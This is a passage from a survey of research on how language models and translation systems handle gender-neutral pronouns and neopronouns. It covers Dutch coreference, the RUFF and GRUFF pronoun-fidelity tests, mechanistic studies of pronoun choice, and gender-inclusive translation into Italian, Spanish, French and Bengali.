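Björklund and Devinney (2023) tested Swedish programs that label each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on. The programs labeled *hen* less reliably than the gendered pronouns. *Transforming Dutch* reports that retraining them with *hen* in just 2% of the sentences removed the gap. Björklund and Devinney worked only on *hen*, so their result does not show whether the programs would also recognize a newer pronoun.

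*Transforming Dutch*, by van Boven, Du and Nguyen, also addresses that question. In a 2016 vote organized by a Dutch transgender network, about 500 people chose *hen/hen/hun* as a gender-neutral pronoun, and *die/hen/diens* has also become common. Both sets reuse existing words. *Hen* is the standard word for plural *them*, and *die* normally means "that" or "who". As non-binary pronouns they take a singular verb, unlike English *they*.

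The researchers trained a coreference system on a million words of Dutch text in which 79.1% of the third-person pronouns were masculine. *Die* occurred 7,282 times and *hen* 290 times, but neither was ever used as a pronoun for one person. To test the system, they made versions of other documents in which every third-person singular pronoun was *hij* ("he"), *zij* ("she"), *hen* or *die*. They replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so only the pronouns differed.

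A Dutch study measured the share of pronouns for which the system found at least one correct earlier reference to the same person. The share was 88.4% for *hij*, 86.7% for *zij*, 75.9% for *hen* and 57.5% for *die*. The overall F1 score fell only from 51.3 for *hij* to 48.4 for *die*, so it hid most of the problem. An overall score could have hidden a similar problem in the Danish test with *høn*.

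This gap arose because the system lacked examples of *hen* and *die* in their new role. Splitting cannot explain it, because all four words are single tokens in the system's vocabulary. The rarity of the words themselves cannot explain it either, since *die* was much more frequent than *hen* but the system handled it worse. *Hen* already referred to people, though only in the plural, while *die* mostly had other uses.

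Van Boven and colleagues then continued the system's training on altered documents, half with *hen* and half with *die*. They compared this with Lauscher and colleagues' method of replacing pronouns with placeholders. The last column gives the average for six Dutch neopronouns that none of the systems had seen:

| System | hij | zij | hen | die | Unseen neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% |
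| Trained further with placeholders | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% | 49.6% |
| Trained further with *hen* and *die* | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 53.4% |

The altered documents almost closed the gap, and the system's F1 on ordinary Dutch text fell by only 0.6 points. With just 30 altered documents, 15 for each pronoun, the scores reached 87.3% for *hen* and 83.7% for *die*. Placeholders did not help, probably because the system learned to handle placeholders but was tested on real pronouns.

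### Pronouns that the training left out

The fix barely helped with the six unseen neopronouns. Adding *hen* and *die* therefore does little for someone who uses *dee* or *zem*, and the system does not meet Lauscher and colleagues' requirement to handle pronouns that nobody had used when it was built.

Teaching the model each new pronoun separately took little data, though. Three altered documents raised the average score from 49.7% to 67.3%, and 15 raised it to 84.5%. This makes regular updates practical for a company that is willing to do them. People who use the newest pronouns would still have to wait for the next update, and someone would have to decide which pronouns to include.

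Before any training, the system's scores on the six neopronouns varied widely. It scored 84.6% on *zhij*, which combines *zij* and *hij*, and 35.7% on *zem*, the one least like existing Dutch pronouns. The system did better with a new word that resembled a familiar one, as Callaway's readers did.

They also complicate the case against splitting. The word learned fastest, *zhij*, has three tokens, while the slowest, *vij* and *zem*, have one each. *Dee* and *vij* began with similar scores, but *dee*, with two tokens, did much better after training. Ovalle's results would lead one to expect the opposite. Six words are too few to establish a rule, and the two studies used different tasks, languages and kinds of model. One possible explanation is that splitting helps when the pieces link a new word to known pronouns and hurts when they link it to unrelated words.

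### Do altered sentences resemble real writing?

All these repairs depend on *synthetic* text, not text that someone wrote about a person who uses the pronoun. Replacing words can produce odd sentences. The Dutch word *vrouw* means both "woman" and "wife", and the rules change it to *persoon*. A sentence about a man who finds his wife and mother after his recovery then describes someone who finds "their person and their parent". Such sentences are uncommon, as the researchers found 17 errors in the 1,111 replacements they checked.

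A more serious concern is that the altered text lacks words that non-binary people may use but the original writers did not, such as *brus*, a Dutch blend of the words for "brother" and "sister". The method also gives everyone in a document the same pronoun, whereas a real article about a person who uses *hen* will probably mention other people who use *hij* or *zij*. But writers can repeat a name where *hen* would be unclear, so real text could be harder or easier than the test.

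Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show an improvement on text by or about non-binary people. Their training and test documents came from the same collection and went through the same replacement rules, so the system may partly have learned patterns created by those rules. Ovalle's group altered biographies in a similar way and tested the models on fixed templates.

The objection is stronger against synthetic tests than against synthetic training. There is hardly any real text with *zem* or *dee* to learn from, and altered sentences do teach a system where a pronoun can stand and what it can refer to. Low test scores are informative too, since a system that cannot link *die* to anyone in a simple altered sentence is unlikely to manage in a real one, but high scores need to be confirmed on real documents. Van Boven and colleagues suggest building a Dutch counterpart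 to GICoref, the English collection of texts by and about trans and non-binary people. A few dozen documents would be too few to train a large model but enough to check whether a system that scores near 90% on altered sentences does as well on real text.

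## Keeping two people's pronouns apart

To write correctly about people who use different pronouns, a language model has to track which pronoun belongs to whom. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) use the term *pronoun fidelity* for reusing the pronoun that a text has given for a person, even if the text mentions someone else in between.

They built a dataset, RUFF, to measure it. This item follows its format, with a technician who uses *they* and a customer who uses *she*:

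| Part | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The technician felt tired because they had slept badly. |
| Distractor | The customer was happy because she had eaten well. |
| Task | The technician said that ___ had finished the repair. |

The correct answer is *they*. Each item has zero to five *distractors*, which are sentences about one other person, who always has a different pronoun.

The items combine the 60 occupations from Winogender with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*, each in subject, object or possessive form. The introduction always contains the exact form that belongs in the gap, so a model never has to derive *xem* from *xe*. There are 7,200 items without a distractor, 86,400 with one and about two million with five. From the full dataset of more than 5 million items, the researchers drew three samples of 2,160 for each number of distractors.

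People find the task easy. Two people completed 600 items each, with one mistake apiece (99.8% accuracy). The mistakes were on different items, and both looked like slips.

### Adding a second person

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 versions of language models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. They scored most of them by probability, as in MISGENDERED, but with only four pronouns to choose from, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They had the chat models generate answers instead.

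Given only the task sentence, all the models tended to choose *he*. With an introduction and no distractor, every model did better than guessing, and the best, MosaicBERT, was right 95% of the time. On average, the models were most accurate with *he*, then *she*, and least accurate with *they* and *xe*.

Whether *they* or *xe* was harder depended on the model. Most masked models, which use the text on both sides of a gap, did better with *xe*. The larger version of BERT scored 78% for *xe* and 60% for *they*. Among the left-to-right models, small ones did very badly with *xe*, and some almost never chose it. Larger ones, with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, did better with *xe* than with *they*, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached 96% for *xe*. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the larger models' trouble with *they* may reflect the difficulty many English speakers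 have with using singular *they* for a specific person.

A single distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Left-to-right models got steadily worse as more were added, and the largest version of Llama 2 was right only 37% of the time with five. Masked models did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered. MosaicBERT scored 87% with five, although that version of Llama 2 has about 500 times as many parameters.

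The researchers suggest that masked models can use the words after the gap to connect the two mentions of the technician. Left-to-right models learn by predicting the next token, which may lead them to favor recent words. But masked models are poor at writing, so a chatbot's developer can't simply switch to one.

Gautam and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers. Suppose a model would choose *he* for a technician if the text gave no pronoun. If it answers *she* in the example above, it has repeated the customer's pronoun, and if it answers *he*, it has used its default. An answer of *xe* would be neither. The researchers left out items where the distractor's pronoun was also the model's default, because a repeat and a default would then look the same. Repeats and defaults made up 74% to 93% of the remaining errors.

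For left-to-right models, the share of errors that were repeats rose with each added distractor, to nearly 85%. Within a family of models, larger ones usually made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were repeats.

One weakness of RUFF is that a program can get every item right with the rule "repeat the first pronoun in the text", because the introduction always comes first. The program doesn't have to connect any pronoun with a person. The models evidently did not follow this rule, but a model trained on RUFF could learn it, so the researchers advise against using the dataset for training. A program that repeats the latest pronoun instead gets every item right when there are no distractors and every item wrong when there are.

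### The same test in German

German should make it easier to keep two people apart, because articles and nouns for people usually carry gender as well. *GRUFF*, a German dataset modeled on RUFF, has more than seven million items. It covers four noun systems and pairs each with a pronoun:

| Noun system | "The vet" | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der Tierarzt | er |
| Feminine | die Tierärztin | sie |
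| De-e | de Tierarzte | en |
| Gender star | dier Tierarzt\*in | xier |

The last two systems include people of any gender. German speakers have not agreed on which neopronoun goes with which noun, so when a text gave no pronoun, the researchers accepted either *en* or *xier* after both types of noun.

The study covered four masked and three left-to-right models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Without an introduction, the models nearly always chose *er* after a masculine noun and *sie* after a feminine one. They almost never chose a neopronoun, even after a noun with a gender star, but they could repeat one once the introduction had used it. A writer who wants a model to use *xier* for someone therefore has to supply the pronoun rather than rely on a gender-inclusive noun.

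Distractors lowered accuracy for all four pronouns. Averaged over all models and all numbers of distractors, accuracy was 66.5% for *er*, 63.2% for *sie*, 66.7% for *xier* and 23.5% for *en*. The differences between the first three were not significant. But the scores for *xier* varied far more than those for *er*, so individual models did not necessarily handle the two equally well. *En* did just as badly with the gender-star nouns as with its own, which suggests that the pronoun itself was the problem. Three people, including one with no previous experience with neopronouns, each filled in 600 items without a mistake.

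The results for *er* and *sie* show that distractors in German do more than push the introduction so far back that a model loses track of it, though that might be all they do in English. In "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___", the feminine noun comes just before the gap, and models given only this sentence nearly always chose *sie*. They often failed to do so when earlier sentences mentioned a pet owner who used *xier*.

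Between 57% and 95% of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun, depending on the model and the number of distractors.

The researchers also found no significant difference between *er* and *sie*, whereas the English models did better with *he* than with *she*. They attribute the German result to noun gender, which gives a model a cue to the right pronoun each time the noun appears. This cue helps people who use a masculine or feminine noun more than people who use newer noun forms, which the models did not connect with any neopronoun. The dataset also leaves out German speakers who avoid pronouns or use *dey*, an adaptation of English *they*.

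### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

When Gautam and colleagues instructed a version of FLAN-T5 to think step by step in a 2024 study, its accuracy fell. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this could help with pronouns, since a model could first note that the technician uses *they* and the customer uses *she*. But FLAN-T5 often skipped the steps and answered immediately, then sometimes gave a different answer at the end.

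In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) tested whether such training works better than an instruction. Gautam compared six existing models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to versions that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on about 800,000 texts written by its reasoning model R1. Three quarters of these texts were step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The comparison used six datasets: three that test coreference, including WinoPron, plus MISGENDERED, RUFF without distractors and RUFF with one distractor.

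Accuracy improved significantly on all six datasets, by an average of 31% in relative terms (from 40% to about 52%, for example). On the tests with two people, the scores ended only just above chance. For RUFF with one distractor, chance is 50%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the two pronouns in the text at random.

Even this gain may be due less to reasoning than it seems. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, so some of their responses were wrong because they didn't answer the question. DeepSeek's training taught them to respond properly as well as to reason. The sixth, a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, could already follow instructions, and it got worse on MISGENDERED and on RUFF without distractors. Gautam also looked at versions of the Qwen models with ordinary instruction training, which generally improved pronoun fidelity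 more than DeepSeek's training did, though DeepSeek's was better for coreference.

Gautam read the model's written reasoning for 116 answers that had become correct after the training and judged it plausible for 78% of them. In one item, Elijah uses the pronouns *ae/aer/aer*, and the gap requires an object form. The model compared the set with *him* and *them* and correctly chose *aer*.

In another item, Keith uses *co/co/cos/coself*. The model's reasoning included a guess that *co* meant a couple of people, and it used *he* for Keith several times, but the final answer was right. A test that scores only the final answer counts this as a success, but Keith could still read the misgendering if a chatbot shows its reasoning to users.

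### Testing causes inside a model

Wrong answers reveal which pronoun a model chose, but different processes can lead to the same choice. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, therefore examined the numbers that models compute while they process a text. They considered three mechanisms, each of which would fill the gap in the technician example differently:

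| Mechanism | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Retrieves the pronoun that the text linked to the technician | they |
| Recency | Copies the latest pronoun | she |
| Stereotype | Uses the pronoun it associates with technicians | he |

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers might find that some of these numbers differ between texts where the technician uses *they* and texts where the technician uses *she*. That would only be a correlation, because the model might not use those numbers to produce its answer.

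Swapping part of a model's internal state can test whether that part affects which pronoun the model chooses. The researchers first run the model on a text in which the technician uses *she* and save part of its internal state. Then they run it on a text in which the technician uses *they*, replacing only the matching part of the state with the saved one. If the model now answers *she* instead of *they*, the swapped part must carry information that determines the answer. If the model still answers *they*, swapping that part was not enough to change the answer.

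Choosing which part to swap is difficult because information about pronouns is spread across many numbers. Trinley and colleagues used a program that searches for the relevant directions and learns how many it needs, somewhat as Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word embeddings. They then counted how often the answer after a swap matched the one expected under a given mechanism.

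They ran this search on six models and found a working part for every mechanism in each of them. At the best layer, 60% to 100% of the swaps produced the predicted answer. No mechanism was strongest in every model. The part for recency was separate, but the parts for binding and stereotype overlapped, which makes sense because both link a pronoun to the word *technician*.

To find out how the mechanisms combine, the researchers fitted a simple formula to ten models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each mechanism adds a weight to the pronoun it favors, and the formula turns the totals into probabilities:

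probability of a pronoun = e^(its total) / (sum of e^(total) over *he*, *she* and *they*)

Suppose binding adds 0.5 to *they*, recency adds 1.5 to *she* and stereotype adds 0.5 to *he*. The formula then gives *she* a probability of 58% and the other two 21% each. The model will usually call the technician *she*, even though it has stored the correct pronoun.

Trinley and colleagues report that this mixture predicts 91% to 99.5% of the models' behavior. These percentages measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the real ones, with 100% meaning identical, not how many predictions are correct. If a model gives *he* 60%, *she* 30% and *they* 10%, and the mixture predicts 40%, 50% and 10%, the similarity is about 97%, even though the mixture gives the highest probability to the wrong pronoun.

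Leaving mechanisms out of the formula is more informative. Removing binding changed the similarity by at most 0.024, and improved it for some models. Removing recency and stereotype lowered it for nine of the ten models, in one case from 0.915 to 0.700. The models therefore seem to have relied mostly on these two shortcuts. But binding and stereotype overlap, so the formula may understate binding's role.

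The researchers also looked at *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the smallest model, they switched off 11 heads that retrieve the pronoun linked to an occupation, and accuracy fell from 94% to 16%. Switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, switching off a single head that copies recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. This would be a simple fix, but each test used only 50 texts, and in four of the six models, switching off the copying heads made accuracy worse.

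The study covers only *he*, *she* and *they*, with at most one distractor. Trinley and colleagues left out neopronouns because tokenizers usually split them into pieces, which makes the swaps harder to set up. The study therefore doesn't show whether models handle neopronouns such as *xe* by the same three mechanisms.

### Why models can pass with one person and fail with two

The high scores of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet in the one-person test by Tang and colleagues are consistent with the results for two people. In a text about one person, the most recent pronoun is also the right one, so the recency shortcut never causes an error.

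A model that retrieves the right person's pronoun in 60% of texts and otherwise repeats the latest pronoun would score 100% on texts with one person and 60% on texts with two people who use different pronouns. Texts with one person therefore cannot distinguish it from a model that always retrieves the right pronoun. Gautam and colleagues gave the same models both kinds of text, so differences between models cannot explain the gap in RUFF.

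In ordinary text, the shortcuts probably harm people with rarer pronouns most. A model that copies the latest pronoun gets Maria's right whenever the last person mentioned also uses *she*, which happens often, but it gets Alex's right only if that person also uses *they*. Occupational stereotypes also mostly lead to *he* or *she*, which is right for some women and men but hardly ever for Alex. RUFF and its German counterpart can't measure this difference, because the two people in an item never share a pronoun.

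The studies of two-person texts have tested these models:

| Study | Models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, MosaicBERT, OPT, Pythia, Llama 2, FLAN-T5 | 70 billion parameters |
| Gautam | Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, with and without DeepSeek's training | 70 billion |
| Trinley and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 | 72 billion |
| *GRUFF* | German and multilingual masked models, SauerkrautLM, Llama 3.3 | 70 billion |

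The studies tested only models that anyone can download, and none is among the strongest of 2026, so the results do not show how often a current commercial chatbot would mix up the technician and the customer. Some earlier failures, such as those with *xe* in one-person tests, disappeared in stronger models.

Hartmann's test of singular and plural *they* provides the closest evidence on stronger models. Like Kimi K3, Gemini 3 Pro (93.6%), GPT-5 (93.1%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (91.7%) did better than the human annotators' majority vote. The models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, which is part of keeping two people apart, but they did not have to choose a pronoun themselves.

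One of Hartmann's results suggests that additional text can still confuse a strong model. In some runs, GPT-5 could open the discussion thread around a comment. It was right 94% of the time when it did not open the thread and 84% when it did. It may have opened the thread mainly for harder comments. But even on comments that Hartmann had marked as needing the thread, GPT-5 did worse in the runs where it could open the thread than in the run where it could not.

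## Translating into languages that mark gender widely

A chatbot that writes in English can leave a person's gender out of a text by using *they*. A program that translates the text into Italian has a harder task, because Italian marks gender on many more words. Take the sentence "The doctor has arrived, and they are tired", where *they* is the doctor's declared pronoun. Here are five ways to put it into Italian:

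| Version | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Il dottore è arrivato ed è stanco. |
| Feminine | La dottoressa è arrivata ed è stanca. |
| Neutral | La persona che esercita la professione medica è arrivata ed è stanca. |
| Schwa | Lə dottorə è arrivatə ed è stancə. |
| Asterisk | L\* dottor\* è arrivat\* ed è stanc\*. |

The pronoun disappears in all five versions because Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns. But in the masculine and feminine versions, the article, noun, participle and adjective all show gender. If the doctor were happy instead of tired, the adjective would be *felice* for anyone, but the translator would still have to choose a form for the other three words.

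### Neutral wording and new endings

The neutral version uses *neutralization*, which means choosing words that express no gender. It translates literally as "The person who practices the medical profession has arrived and is tired". *Arrivata* and *stanca* have feminine endings only because they agree with *persona*, a grammatically feminine noun that can refer to people of any gender.

The last two versions use *neomorphemes*, new word endings that mark neither masculine nor feminine. The schwa (ə) stands for the first vowel in English *about*. Its users often write plurals with a separate ending, ɜ.

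Neutral wording uses only existing words, so any reader can understand it, but it can be long and vague. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, note that such phrases are acceptable mainly in formal and institutional texts. The neutral sentence about the doctor, for example, might pass in a hospital's regulations but would sound absurd in a message to a friend. They also note that some Italian words, such as those for family relations, are arguably impossible to neutralize.

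Neomorphemes keep the sentence short and the word for "doctor" recognizable, but readers have to know what they mean, and there is no standard way to use them. Some people write *unu scienziatu* for "a scientist" instead of using a schwa or an asterisk, and those who use the schwa have two competing plural articles, *lɜ* and *ɜ*. According to Piergentili and colleagues, these forms appear mostly in LGBTQ communities and informal writing, though acceptance is growing.

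The two strategies also differ in what a reader can learn about a person's gender. *Gender-Neutral Language Use in the Context of Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Kostikova, 2023) reviews research that calls neutral wording *indirect* non-binary language and new forms *direct*. Direct language openly shows respect and support for non-binary people, while indirect language suits groups of mixed gender. *Lə dottorə* signals that the doctor may be non-binary, which a reader could not tell from *la persona*. The neutral wording is therefore worse for a doctor who wants others to recognize their gender, but better for one who has not told their colleagues.

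### The masculine default

Translation programs seldom choose either strategy unprompted. When the source text gives no gender, they mostly use the masculine.

Research on this problem also began with two genders. WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019, combines the English sentences of Winogender and WinoBias. It tests whether a translation gives each occupation the gender of its English pronoun. If the English calls a farmer *she*, for example, the translation should use the feminine form of the word. In 2018, Google Translate began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation for some ambiguous inputs. This spares many users a wrong guess, but neither option suits a doctor who doesn't want a gendered form.

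In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues changed the pronouns in WinoMT to *they* and had three fairly small language models translate the sentences into Italian. Among translations where an automatic tool detected a gender for the occupation, that gender was masculine in 85.3% of those by Llama 2 and 75.2% of those by TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 further trained for translation. Because these percentages exclude the remaining translations, a model would get no credit for good neutral wording.

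*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) used hand annotation to compare English sentences with their Italian translations. When the English left a person's gender open and TowerInstruct's translation marked one, it was masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times. For mBART, an older translation model, the counts were 221 and 29. One of TowerInstruct's translations used both genders for the same person. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", it translated "dry" as the feminine *asciutta* and "nice" as the masculine *bravo*.

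The models did not always have to choose a gender. Under the annotators' scheme, the English had 1,559 references to people, but TowerInstruct's Italian had only 754 gendered words, mainly because Italian drops so many pronouns.

Larger and newer systems also tend to use the masculine. Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered personal pronouns, so a program translating from Basque into Spanish or French often has to add a gender or word the sentence to avoid one. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various occupations. They compared the results with employment statistics from the Basque Country.

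All the systems used the masculine too often. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in those statistics, but across the systems most translated housekeepers were masculine, more than 20 times as many as the share of men would predict. Nurses were the only occupation that several systems consistently made mostly feminine. Murillo and colleagues used Google's programming interface, so their results don't show which alternatives its website now offers.

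Grammar explains part of this preference. In Spanish and French, the masculine is also the usual form for a person of unknown gender, so a masculine word for "housekeeper" does not necessarily refer to a man. Employment statistics are also an odd standard for a good translation. A system that matched them perfectly would translate 96.5% of housekeepers as feminine and the rest as masculine, leaving no neutral sentences.

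### When a program ignores a neutral pronoun

A program that translates into English can usually avoid these difficulties by writing *they*. In 2023, ChatGPT did not. For *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) gave it 50 Bengali sentences such as "*Shey* is a doctor". *Shey* is a pronoun for a person of any gender. They repeated the test on ten days and found these translations:

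| Translation of *shey* | Occupations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always *he* | 29 | doctor, engineer |
| Always *she* | 11 | nurse, hairdresser |
| Always *he/she* | 6 | lawyer, officer |
| Varied from day to day | 4 | chef, janitor |

ChatGPT never used *they*. A person's actions could influence its choice of pronoun more than their occupation did. It used *he* for a doctor in the simple sentences but *she* in a sentence about a doctor who gets up, cooks and goes to work. Tests in Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish gave similar results, with *he* for 35 to 39 of the 50 occupations.

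In the other direction, from English to Bengali, ChatGPT translated "They are a doctor" with a plural pronoun, which made the sentence ungrammatical. It made this mistake with all 50 occupations. Although Bengali pronouns don't mark gender, ChatGPT used the more respectful pronoun *tini* for men but not for women in the same occupations.

Translation programs had even more trouble with neopronouns than with the Bengali pronoun, which millions of people use every day. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) had Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL translate 164 English sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not offer Farsi). The sentences used *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe*, *ey*, the noun-based *vam*, an emoji and the number 0 as pronouns. Native speakers judged whether each translation was grammatical, whether it kept the meaning, and what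 had happened to the pronoun.

The programs translated about nine in ten instances of *he*, *she* and *they*, but copied about 58% of instances of *xe* and *ey* unchanged. Copying is not always wrong, since some people want to keep their English pronoun in other languages, but the programs often treated the copied word as something other than a pronoun. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, which means she found a kind of ring called an Eir ring. In another sentence, one program capitalized *vam*, so it looked like a second person's name.

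When the programs did translate *xe* or *ey*, 56% of the results were gendered pronouns. The results for *they* were better. Of the translations that used an existing singular pronoun, 65% used a neutral one. But only half of the Italian translations of sentences with *they* were grammatical. The programs translated the neutral Danish *hen* into English as *he* about 72% of the time and never as *they*, although *they* would have been an easy choice.

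All four products have changed since 2023, so these figures are poor evidence of how often they make such errors today. The figures do show that gender-neutral pronouns can be mistranslated in several ways, and a test that checks only for misgendering would miss the Eir ring.

### Scoring neutral translations

To measure whether a program can write neutrally, researchers need sentences where neutral wording is right and others where it is not. Otherwise, a program that neutralized everything would get a perfect score. GeNTE, an English–Italian test set from 2023, therefore has 750 sentences of each kind. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues extended it to Spanish, German and Greek in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025). The expanded set, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences for each of the four languages.

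All the sentences come from European Parliament proceedings. In one half, the English reveals a person's gender, as when a speaker calls a commissioner *he*, and the translation should be gendered too. In the other half, the gender is unspecified, as in a sentence about pensioners. The usual Italian word, *i pensionati*, is masculine, so a professional translator supplied *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people") as a neutral alternative. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) gives another example, *tutta la cittadinanza* ("the whole citizenry"). Parliamentary language makes the task easier in one respect, because people accept neutral wording most readily in institutional writing, as *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) points out.

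Savoldi and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each translation as gendered or neutral, and the score is the share of translations of the right kind. On 1,000 translations that people had also classified, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time. A program cannot score the translations by comparing them word for word with the translators' versions, because three professionals who neutralized the same sentences all chose the same wording only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language.

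The researchers tested five freely available models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to label an English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. The models mostly labeled sentences correctly and translated gendered ones reliably, but they often used gendered words to translate sentences they had labeled neutral. For many combinations of model and language, this happened more than half the time. Qwen 2.5, the largest model, did best overall. Neutral translation was hardest in Italian and Greek.

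The models could evidently recognize when a translation should be neutral but had trouble wording it that way. Detailed guidelines on neutral wording helped, especially with the larger models. An analysis of which parts of the input influenced Qwen's translations also suggests that wording was the difficulty. The examples of neutral translations and the guidelines had the most influence, while the label "neutral" had about the same influence whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered.

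A model could score high on mGeNTE and still produce a bad sentence about the doctor. Many of the test's neutral sentences are about groups or people in general, for whom a phrase like "pensioned people" works well. Under the guidelines, models should also avoid neomorphemes, so the test measures only one of the two strategies.

### Scoring neomorphemes

Neo-GATE, by Piergentili and colleagues, tests the other strategy for Italian. It has 841 English sentences about people of unknown gender, such as "The department chair said they might hire new professors". In the Italian references, placeholders replace gendered endings and small gendered words such as articles. Researchers can fill the placeholders using whichever proposed system they want to test, such as schwas or asterisks.

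For every word that shows gender, Neo-GATE lists a masculine, a feminine and a new form. A program then looks for these words in a model's translation and computes four scores:

- **Coverage:** the share of listed words that the translation contains in any of the three forms.
- **Accuracy:** the share of those found words that have the new form.
- **Coverage-weighted accuracy:** coverage multiplied by accuracy, which is the share of all listed words that appear in the new form.
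- **Mis-generation:** the number of other words with a neomorpheme, relative to the number of listed words.

Suppose the doctor sentence were in the test, with four listed words, and a model wrote *Lə dottorə è arrivato ed è esaustə*. Three listed words appear in some form (*lə*, *dottorə* and *arrivato*), so coverage is 75%. Two of the three have the new ending, so accuracy is 67%, and the weighted score is 50%. The scoring can also penalize a good synonym. The last word, *esaustə* ("exhausted"), has a suitable ending, but the list has only forms of *stanco* ("tired"), so it counts as a mis-generation and raises the mis-generation score to 25%.

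Many real errors were worse. For example, the model Mixtral translated "I hope the shaman can help us" with *sperə* instead of *spero*. The *-o* in *spero* means "I" and doesn't mark gender, so changing it to *-ə* makes the verb meaningless.

The table shows results for four models from 2024. The middle columns give coverage-weighted accuracy, first with only a description of the task and then in each model's best setting with solved examples. The last column gives mis-generation in that best setting.

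| Model | Asterisk, no examples | Best result with examples | Mis-generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Mixtral | 13.4% | 49.0% | 84.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 0.0% | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 | 0.3% | 5.4% | 18.5% |

GPT-4 got more than half the words right but also added nearly one stray neomorpheme for every two listed words, so few Italian readers would want to use its text without correcting it. Mixtral reached 90% accuracy in one setting by putting neomorphemes nearly everywhere. TowerInstruct was trained specifically for translation, yet it never produced a neomorpheme without examples. The characters ə, ɜ and \* were almost absent from the data used for its final training.

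GPT-4's successors may handle the endings much better, as newer models do with *xe* in English. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can use the schwa when instructed to, and someone would still have to decide when to give that instruction.

### What non-binary people want and write

Lauscher and colleagues asked 44 people, most of whom they reached through LGBTQ groups and Queer in AI, how a program should translate their pronouns or those of their friends. The most popular answer was to use a pronoun in the other language that people commonly associate with the same identity. Other answers were to avoid pronouns, copy the original one or list several. Many chose more than one option, and there was no consensus.

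German speakers translated even a short sentence, "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", in different ways. One repeated the name Liam, one left out the second subject, one wrote *die Person* ("the person") and one used the neopronoun *dey*.

People may write differently from how they answer a survey. Flesch and Burnett (2025), in *Characterizing Non-binary French*, therefore collected posts from Reddit, Twitter and three French forums by people who had stated that they were non-binary. They examined how these people gendered themselves after *je suis* ("I am") and similar phrases. To write "I am happy", for example, a person must choose the masculine *content*, the feminine *contente*, a newer form such as *content.e*, or a neutral word.

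Of 1,564 such expressions by 137 people, 57% were masculine, 26% neutral, 11% feminine and 6% non-binary. Only 24 people used a non-binary form. Nearly all of these forms combined the masculine and feminine with a punctuation mark, usually a period. None used the entirely new endings that some grammars of non-binary French propose, such as *amix* for "friend".

The overall percentages hide large differences between people. Flesch and Burnett sorted the 21 most frequent users of such expressions into three groups, leaving out neutral words:

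| Number of people | Feminine | Masculine | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.0% | 93.5% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 55.9% | 33.0% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 22.6% | 67.0% |

The groups are small, and Reddit users wrote most of the masculine forms, so the proportions may be quite different among French speakers in general. It is also unclear why so many used the masculine. Some may prefer it, while others may see it as the neutral default or find the alternatives awkward. Writers do not always switch between forms deliberately. Many French pairs, such as *désolé* and *désolée* ("sorry"), sound the same, and women and men sometimes mix up their spellings too. Still, five of 23 non-binary writers varied a great deal between masculine and feminine, compared with two of 19 women and two of 38 men.

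The setting also seems to matter. In a forum thread about non-binary identities, 35% of the expressions were non-binary and 12% were masculine, compared with 2% and 66% on Reddit. Different people wrote in the two places, but the same person might also write *content.e* among friends and *content* in a job application.

### Why one rule cannot fit everyone

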